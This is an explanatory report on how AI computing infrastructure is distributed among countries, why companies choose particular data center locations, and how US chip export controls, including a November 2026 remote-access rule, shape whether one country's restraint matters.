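# How AI infrastructure spreads between countries, and whether one country's restraint can still matter

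## What AI infrastructure is and which countries hold it

AI infrastructure is the specialized chips, data centers, networks and power supply that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it is in the United States, with China a distant second. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and the developing world are trying to get more, often because they think relying on foreign data centers weakens their sovereignty.

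The spread of this hardware matters to an old argument in AI policy about whether one country changes anything by slowing down, or whether others simply build instead. The answer depends on the kind of restraint. A country or locality can limit the data centers on its own territory (host restraint). A country that controls chips or chipmaking tools can limit who buys them (supplier restraint). A company can slow or pause the training or release of its models, by choice or because the law requires it (developer restraint). Each kind affects a different holder of computing power, or compute, and these holders are not easy to identify.

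### What an AI data center contains

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, or comparable processors from Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and where, divides the cost of such a chip into the processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the advanced packaging that joins the two, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. HBM is stacks of memory placed close beside the processor so that data can move between them very quickly.

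Besides AI chips, a data center needs network switches, ordinary processors to manage the chips, storage, cooling, power delivery, a building and land. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that a site typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it. One of the larger sites of 2026, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

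Companies use these sites for two kinds of work. The first, training, produces a model. Over weeks or months, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers (the parameters) a little at each step. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so training works best on a very large number of chips with fast links between them, ideally on one site.

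Inference runs the finished model for users. A single request needs far fewer chips than training does, and requests are usually independent of each other, so a company can spread inference over many smaller sites and put some of them near its customers. Inference is also often limited more by how fast a chip can read from memory than by how fast it can do arithmetic, because the chip has to read the model's parameters to produce each word or so of an answer. Epoch AI therefore built an index of inference capacity that includes memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

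### How to count chips of different speeds

Counting chips alone gives a poor picture of a country's position. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of their computing power, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, citing Epoch AI data. The average chip that went to China was thus roughly half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

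The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (8-bit numbers are a compact format common in AI work), divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

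Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed.

This unit measures only rated speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit for lack of a better one, but notes that a chip's usefulness also depends on memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software. The caveat matters most for Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI warns may not match their rated speed in practice.

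The world's stock of AI compute exceeded 15 million H100e and drew more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI data published in January 2026 and reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Later estimates for the end of 2025 are higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million.

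### Four meanings of "diffusion"

"The diffusion of AI" can mean any of four things, and arguments about restraint go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

AI infrastructure can spread as hardware, meaning chips that physically arrive in a country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes a US export rule whose name uses "diffusion" in this sense. Infrastructure can also spread as access, since a company can use chips located in another country. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner, without bringing them into China, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit such an arrangement, subject to end-use restrictions and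 checks against sanctions lists.

AI capability can spread between countries without any chips moving. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can download its parameters and run it. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on tests of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Everyday use, meaning the share of people and firms that have taken up AI tools, can be widespread even in a country with no AI data center. Economists usually mean this kind of use when they discuss the spread of AI.

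### Three measures of a country's share

Epoch AI has published three estimates of who holds the world's compute, in which China's share is 15%, about 10% and just over 5%.

The highest figure comes from a list of known clusters, which are large groups of AI chips in one place. Researchers find the clusters through news reports, company statements and other public sources, and record each one's estimated chip count, owner and location, along with how certain the entry is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses this list to trace national shares over time. By Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on the list as of May 2025, and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, all strong in traditional supercomputing, had marginal shares, and NDTV puts the whole European Union below 5%.

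The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *Epoch AI*, a trade briefing by Tech Jack Solutions that cites Epoch AI's documentation. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's actual share could still be below 15%, because the list also omits most American capacity and may omit a larger fraction of it than of Chinese capacity.

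Customs records cover much more AI hardware than public announcements do, because a chip bound for an unannounced data center still has to pass through a port. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI uses these records to track shipments of AI hardware across borders, and adds what countries make for themselves. By this measure, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

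Customs data have no separate category for "AI chips". The World Trade Organization's classification of AI-related goods covers roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to finished servers. Federal Reserve staff note that a substantial share of these goods have nothing to do with AI, so analysts have to estimate how much of the trade is relevant. The declared destination is also not always the real one. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. A chip in Malaysia also counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it.

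The lowest estimate of China's share is based on ownership. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by dividing chipmakers' sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" that own very large cloud data centers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

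Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to where they are or who uses them. The hyperscalers build data centers in many countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts those rented chips as belonging to the cloud companies. If a developer pauses a training run on rented chips, their owner may be able to rent them to someone else.

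The figures also cover different dates (one is a snapshot from May 2025, one a running total since 2022, and one a stock at the end of 2025), but for China, most of the gap between the ownership and customs figures seems to come from what the owners' count excludes. That count gives China just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, or a little more than 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips through 2025 brings China to about 1.7 million, or 8 to 9% of the world total, which is close to the customs figure.

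China also uses rented chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that about 24% of China's compute would come from remote access to data centers abroad by the end of the year, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. It expected the share to reach 31% by the end of 2027. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports these figures and the institute's warning that such use is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely disclose their customers. If rented chips make up 24% of the total, adding them raises the 1.7 million to about 2.2 million.

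ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e of compute. One of its writers added up every source of supply, another worked backwards from what Chinese models need, and they compared results only at the end. It is encouraging that the two estimates agreed, although the newsletter claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. China can probably use roughly a tenth of the world's compute or slightly more, which is around twice what its companies appear to own.

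### Territory, operator and chip vendor

A government that wants control over compute also has to deal with the fact that several countries can have power over the same data center. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips are inside. A Microsoft data center in Germany that runs on Nvidia chips is on German territory, but its owner and chip vendor are both American.

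They applied this scheme to nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* summarizes the results. Of the providers' 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centers), 132 had AI chips, and these were in just 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips for inference. The same researchers have used this division elsewhere to map countries as Compute North, Compute South or Compute Desert. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa was the only African one.

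In the census, the AI-equipped regions were split fairly evenly by location, with 26 in the United States, 27 in the European Union and 22 in China. These figures don't reflect capacity, since a region with a few thousand chips counts as much as one with half a million. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI-equipped regions run by domestic operators, though the list may be somewhat longer because the census left out small local providers. Almost everyone depends on Nvidia's chips, which are made overwhelmingly in Taiwan.

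In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for data center projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, to see who operated them. They found 775 projects, built or planned, worth about $360 billion. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, and the researchers could confirm a domestic operator for only 11%.

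These numbers are rough. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, investment is a loose stand-in for computing power, and Chinese projects are probably underrepresented. The researchers also couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the value. US companies ran about three-quarters of the value with a known operator, so their share of the total could well be higher than 48%.

Operators matter because a state can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues estimate how far such claims could take the US government. They start from a market estimate that 54% of world capacity is on US soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

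0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So the US might have some legal claim over about 76% of the world's compute, or 80% if the AI figure is used instead of the general one. A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, because the host country may assert its own. The outcome then depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments.

The levels correspond to the kinds of restraint. A host government can close its territory to new building. A supplier country can act through its chip vendors, which gives the United States wide reach, since every AI project in the dataset with information about its GPUs used American designs. However, an export license is effective mainly before the chip is delivered. For chips already running abroad, Richardson and colleagues see the operator as the more useful point of contact, since it could keep records on its customers,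 check their commitments and enforce rules on them.

### Whether concentration is falling

The world's AI computing capacity is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. These rates are for newly sold chips, which add to the existing stock.

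So far this growth has not made countries' shares more equal. According to Epoch AI import data reported by Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. A few large deliveries could distort the half-year figure, but the ownership data show a similar trend, with the hyperscalers' share rising and Chinese companies' share falling.

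A country can therefore build a lot of capacity and still see its share of the world total fall. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, of which a leading country holds 14 million and a follower 1 million. Over the next year, world capacity grows 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI measured recently. If the follower and all the remaining countries double their stocks, the follower's share falls from 5% to just under 4%, while the leader's rises from 70% to about 77%.

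| | Start (million H100e) | Share | One year later (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 14 | 70% | 40 | 77% |
| Follower | 1 | 5% | 2 | 4% |
| All others | 5 | 25% | 10 | 19% |
| World | 20 | 100% | 52 | 100% |

The follower would have needed 2.6 million chips to stay at 5%. If it had obtained no new chips, perhaps because a supplier cut it off, its share would have dropped below 2% within the year, even with all its old chips still running.

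Even so, the follower has gained in absolute terms. It now has 2 million H100e, nearly three times the capacity of the New Carlisle site. If it can bring enough of those chips together, it can attempt training runs that were too large for it a year earlier.

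## How companies choose the country for a data center

Most governments that want more AI infrastructure have to attract a company that could build somewhere else. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a financial model of how companies decide where to build. Its main result is that a company usually gains more from starting early than from either cheap electricity or tax breaks, which policy debates often focus on.

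### What a company has to weigh

Companies usually consider power first, because a large site needs hundreds of megawatts and many grids have little to spare. According to Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Moving bits instead of watts*, a very large data center takes one to two years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. In Northern Virginia, which has roughly 13% of the world's operational data center capacity, new sites wait five to seven years for a grid connection.

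While they wait for a grid connection, many companies generate their own electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or engines. This costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, and the equipment is scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

Permits also differ widely between places. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the paper that presents the Carnegie model. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Permits and power largely determine the time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running.

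The company also needs chips, which require a US export license in many countries, and capital. The largest American firms can pay for a site out of their own cash flow, while others have to borrow, which costs more in riskier countries. When Qu and colleagues looked for suitable sites worldwide, they excluded places where capital would cost more than the site was likely to earn, mainly in parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe.

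Companies next consider their customers, some of whom need their data to stay in the country. Taxes also matter, and India offers foreign operators a twenty-year tax holiday that could save an eligible 100-megawatt (MW) site more than half a billion dollars. Finally, companies consider legal and physical risks. Copyright law makes it hard to train frontier models in some countries. Iranian strikes have damaged data centers in the Gulf, and many commercial insurance policies don't cover armed conflict.

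### Why land and labor matter little

Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data center, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. This equipment costs about the same everywhere. The remaining 20% includes land, construction, cooling and electrical systems.

A 100 MW data center costs about $3.2 billion at the cost per megawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Roughly $640 million of that is for everything except computing equipment, so building in a country where those items are 25% cheaper would save the company $160 million, or 5% of the total. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States, but it ranks lower in the Carnegie model because its projects take longer.

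A tariff on servers, an insurance premium on the whole site or a higher interest rate also affects the other 80%, because it applies to the chips themselves.

Companies that have to build their own power supply are also an exception, because location can matter a great deal to their construction costs. Qu and colleagues estimate that construction, excluding the computing equipment itself, costs an average of $17.70 per watt of that equipment if these companies stay near today's hubs and $9.60 if they can move to better locations. On a 100 MW site, the difference is $810 million.

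### The Carnegie model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a new 100 MW site with Nvidia's GB200 chips in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They assume the owner is a hyperscaler that pays from its own cash flow. The site either waits for a grid connection or runs on gas until it gets one, and the published results average the two cases.

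Each site runs for twelve years, reaches full capacity a year after it opens and replaces its chips every four years. The owner can rent out a GB200 for $10 an hour at first, less as newer chips appear, and 70% of the capacity is in use on average. At full capacity the site initially earns nearly $200 million a month. The model subtracts capital costs, operating costs and each country's taxes, and converts what is left into today's money:

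life-cycle value = sum of each year's cash flow ÷ (1 + r)^t + terminal value

Here t is the number of years until the money arrives, and r is the cost of capital, about 6% a year after inflation. The terminal value represents the site's worth after twelve years. It is eight times average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, also discounted to the present.

A US site comes out at roughly $10 billion. The table lists how much of that the owner loses when one condition changes.

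| Change to a US site | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Delay of three months | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | 172 |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Immediate tax write-off of equipment ends | 61 |
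| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

A one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's value. A company should therefore be willing to pay double the US electricity price to get its site running a year earlier.

### Why a year is worth so much

The reason is mostly present value. At a 6% cost of capital, $100 that arrives in a year is worth $100 ÷ 1.06 = $94.34 today, because $94.34 invested now at 6% would grow to $100. When a project starts a year late, all its income and spending moves back a year, so its whole value shrinks by the same factor:

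$10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion

The loss is about $570 million, close to the model's $543 million.

Electricity matters much less. A constant draw of 100 MW uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $61 million, or about nine days of revenue at the initial rate. Doubling the price would add another $61 million a year, a real cost but a small one compared with a 5.5% cut in total value.

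By the same arithmetic, a delay removes more of a project's value when the cost of capital is higher. At a 10% cost of capital, a year's delay removes 9% of the value if the revenue is only postponed and none is lost. In practice, a late developer may also have chips sitting in a warehouse and may fall behind rivals who trained their next model sooner.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) also found that speed mattered more than the price of energy. The study compared ways of powering a site with 100,000 GPUs across the continental United States. Grid power was generally the cheapest per kilowatt-hour, but getting a connection took two and a half to five years, while building solar panels with batteries took two. When the study counted each idle GPU as a loss of $2.40 an hour, the market rent of an H100, solar with batteries became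 the cheapest option in 85% of locations. That figure fell to 55% when the study assumed that a gas plant could be running in three years instead of about four.

They assume that rent lost while chips sit idle is never recovered, so a year's delay costs 100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 an hour, or about $2.1 billion. This is pessimistic, because companies usually receive their chips near the end of construction and could often use them elsewhere. But the result doesn't depend on the full $2.40, since solar beat the grid in half of all locations at any rent above $1.61 an hour.

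### How a year changes the ranking

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the following times to first operation.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Most of the other countries take two to three years. The US figure is the average of 18 months for sites with their own power and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid.

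The ranking by life-cycle value follows these times closely. The UAE is first, 3.5% ahead of the United States in second place, and Germany is last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If it built nine months faster, it would overtake the UAE. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

These large jumps in rank are possible because the countries' sites are close in value. A US site that loses 5.5% of its value drops below Finland, Canada and India, so all three must start within about 5.5% of the United States. A single slow permit or grid reform can change the order. A host government therefore has real influence over where a site goes, though a project it turns away may still be built elsewhere.

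The baseline for the UAE leaves out the war with Iran, but two other scenarios include it. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of capital expenditure a year. The UAE is then 1.7% below the United States. In a long war, construction takes a year longer, the same costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% of capital expenditure a year. This puts the UAE in sixth place, 7.8% below the United States.

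Delay explains only part of this. The long war lowers the UAE's figure by about 11 percentage points relative to the United States, while a one-year delay lowers a US site's by 5.5%. If delay has about the same effect on a UAE site, roughly half the damage comes from insurance and construction. Insurance is probably the larger part, because the premium is due every year, while a 20% rise in costs outside computing equipment adds only about 4% to the capital cost, and only once.

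Both scenarios may underestimate the cost of war insurance. One estimate cited in the paper put the price in the Gulf after the fighting began at $5 million for $100 million of coverage, or 5%. A company that insured its whole site at that rate would pay five times what the long-war scenario assumes.

### How far to trust the ranking

I trust the cost of delay much more than the ranking of the countries, because the cost follows from simple discounting, while the ranking depends on estimates that could easily be off by several months.

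For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from twenty large projects in Epoch AI's data, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to both figures because queues have grown and the data may favor unusually fast projects. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is more than twice the gap between the US and UAE timelines. They report moderate to low confidence in the other countries' timelines, and the Indian grid estimate relies mainly on two projects. None of the timelines include the search for land or early planning.

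The model's assumption that a site earns the same revenue in every country could matter even more. The model mostly uses public data because companies keep their contracts private. A 5% rise in revenue increases life-cycle value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead. In January 2026, cloud prices in most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher. At the same ratio, 23% more revenue would add almost 40% to the value of a South Korean site and probably move it from near the bottom to first place. These were prices for renting older chips for inference, and they could fall as more capacity opens. South Korea is therefore unlikely to be that attractive, but local demand could still easily outweigh a year's delay.

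Actual construction only partly fits the model. As expected, the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are overwhelmingly in the United States. The exceptions are in Johor (Malaysia), Batam (Indonesia), Sines (Portugal), Zhangbei (China) and the UAE, and of these countries only the UAE is among the model's ten. The Johor site had about 280,000 H100e by January 2026, while Epoch AI expected the first phase of Stargate UAE, with about 250,000, in December.

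The model also covers only commercial data centers, whereas a government that pays for its own may accept a poor return in exchange for control. The authors want a coalition of democracies to lead in AI infrastructure, and they recommend faster permits and grid connections. Their finding about delay supports that recommendation but doesn't depend on their policy goal, since anyone can reproduce most of it by applying a discount rate. A greater limitation is that the ten countries include no estimate for China or Saudi Arabia, so the ranking can't show how democracies compare with their main rivals.

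### Which work can move

Training is the easiest AI work to place far from users. A training run lasts months and no user is waiting for an answer. Newkirk and colleagues point out that a company can therefore place it wherever power is available without losing performance. Many AI workloads can also shift to another time or place when electricity prices change, according to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

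Inference for users has to respond quickly, but the distances can still be large. Qu and colleagues assume that 25% of the work on AI servers can go anywhere, that 5% has to stay local (for example, control of robots and autonomous vehicles), and that the rest needs a response within 100 milliseconds. They allow 5 milliseconds for processing and 0.010 milliseconds per kilometer for the round trip through optical fiber, and add 20% because cables don't run straight. The maximum distance is then:

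(100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

London to Abu Dhabi is about 5,500 km, so a data center in the UAE could serve British users within this limit. At 50 milliseconds the maximum distance would be 3,750 km, which rules out Abu Dhabi but not the Nordic countries. The percentages are assumptions, not measurements, and delay in a busy network can be longer. Companies seem to care less about distance than they used to. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) maps AI data centers worldwide and describes a shift from dispersed sites near users to large regional clusters, with Amazon spreading its sites most widely.

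Legal limits are often stricter than technical ones. Many countries have privacy or data-sovereignty laws that require some computing work to stay inside the border, and governments have strong reasons to keep military and intelligence systems at home. Qu and colleagues calculate that moving work between countries could let more than 95% of the data center capacity waiting for grid connections come online in 2030. In their model, the preferred locations are Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. But the model leaves out data security, and they say the gain depends on governments removing barriers to data flows and foreign data centers, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

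A government that slows data center construction at home is therefore most likely to keep the inference that its own laws require companies to run there. It has much less control over training, which companies can move to any country that has enough electricity and can get the chips.

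## How American export licenses decide which countries can build

A country with cheap electricity and quick permits still needs chips, and the US government controls who can buy almost all of the best ones. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed an American license to ship advanced AI chips to most buyers in about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Elsewhere, they usually need one only if a company from China or another restricted country will own the chips or rent a lot of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and grants the licenses, which are the main tool of supplier restraint.

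### Why Washington can license chips made in Taiwan

Most countries control only goods that leave their own territory, but American export law covers much more. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, the law applies to goods of American origin wherever they are, anything shipped from the United States, and foreign goods whose share of American content exceeds a threshold (generally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations). It also applies to some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or production equipment.

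The last ground, known as the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. It can cover a product that a foreign company makes entirely abroad, with no American parts, and never ships through the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the product need only be based on an American design, or made with American design software or equipment designed in America. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with American software and machines. A server company that sends those chips from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore needs Washington's permission. The chips stay under American control even inside a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026).

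BIS has even claimed authority over Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. That claim is much harder to enforce, because BIS can tell the manufacturer and the seller of Nvidia's chips to stop supplying a customer but can't stop Huawei from supplying its own.

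### From a rule about China to quotas for most of the world

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and applied mainly to China and Macau. Whether a chip was controlled depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that test with one based on performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also changed which destinations needed a license. BIS had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get around the first rule, so it extended the requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The countries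 added included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). These Gulf states came under licensing mainly because Chinese companies might use them to get around the controls.

The Biden administration went much further in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. It put 18 close allies in a favored first tier and would have given many other countries fixed allocations of computing power. Large cloud companies could apply for a general approval, but approved companies from a list of trusted countries could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside those countries. A company with 5 million H100e,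 roughly what Google holds, could have placed at most 1.25 million outside them.

Companies never had to comply with these quotas. The rule appeared in January 2025 and would have required compliance from May 15, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the tiers, the general approval for data centers and a separate control on the parameters of advanced AI models. The older licensing rules for China, the Gulf and other destinations stayed in force throughout.

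With a published quota, each government would at least have known how many chips its companies could expect. In the Gulf, the number now depends on what each government can negotiate with Washington.

### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

None of these rules clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes. On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to restrict this. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects public comments. This one took effect on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and comments are open until January 19, 2027.

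A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" to certain companies. Those companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

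TPP stands for total processing performance, the unit in which BIS measures a chip's computing power:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast and the TPP is the same. The aggregate is simply the sum over all the chips, as CustomsMobile's copy of the export regulations states. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

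12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

This agrees with TechCrunch's calculation of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed. If the chips were twice as fast, about 380 would be enough.

This threshold is very low by industry standards. If each of the 36,000 chips that ByteDance uses in Malaysia is as fast as an H100, their total would be at least 47 times the threshold. The abandoned Diffusion Rule let companies ship more than twice the threshold amount without a license, as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

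### What a supplier has to check

Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell servers to a data center in Norway. Norway isn't on any list of risky destinations, so the sale itself needs no license. But the supplier has to find out who the data center's customers are and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and it must keep records of the data center's own checks. If the data center can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

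Suppose the Norwegian site rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That is 7.9 million TPP, so the supplier can go ahead. If the Chinese company rents another 400 at a Swedish site that shares workloads with the Norwegian one, BIS adds the two rentals together, which makes 14.2 million TPP, and the supplier needs a license. BIS treats data centers as linked if they share resources and work "as a unified whole", even if they are in different countries.

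The calculation also includes customers that serve Chinese companies, such as a Norwegian startup that rents chips to train a model for one or that provides models to one. It is less clear how to add up several Chinese customers at the same site. WilmerHale describes the threshold as the total access of all restricted companies, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group.

An operator could try to avoid the rule by running many small sites that don't share work, each below the threshold. This might work for inference, but it would help little with training a large model. If BIS can enforce the rule, it will probably restrict training more than inference.

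Companies that use chips only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social media companies do, can be exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software. Its status is uncertain because, as Katten notes, BIS's introduction to the rule contradicts it by giving operators of recommendation systems only 90 days before they need a license.

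### Chips already abroad

Earlier controls applied mainly when chips were delivered, but this rule also covers chips that a data center installed long ago. If a site starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs permission, even if it had no part in importing the chips. American operators abroad are not exempt.

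Data centers that already served restricted companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. BIS says it will judge applications case by case, which is milder than its policy of presuming it will refuse direct sales to China, except for some slower chips. Legal 500 points out that BIS hasn't explained how it will decide, or what happens to a data center whose application is still pending when the 90 days end.

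BIS also announced that part of the restriction was already in force, because it interprets an older rule as requiring a license if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. It invited companies that had broken this rule to report themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, Nvidia has warned its clients that at least 51% of their customers should come from outside China.

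BIS's authority to do all this is doubtful. The agency used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also asked Congress for a law, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by late November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). A data center operator could argue in court that BIS wouldn't have asked for the law if it already had the power. The argument seems strongest for chips already in place, since a sale of new chips is an export under any interpretation of the law.

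### Licenses for five more countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that someone may secretly pass the chips on to China or another restricted country. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

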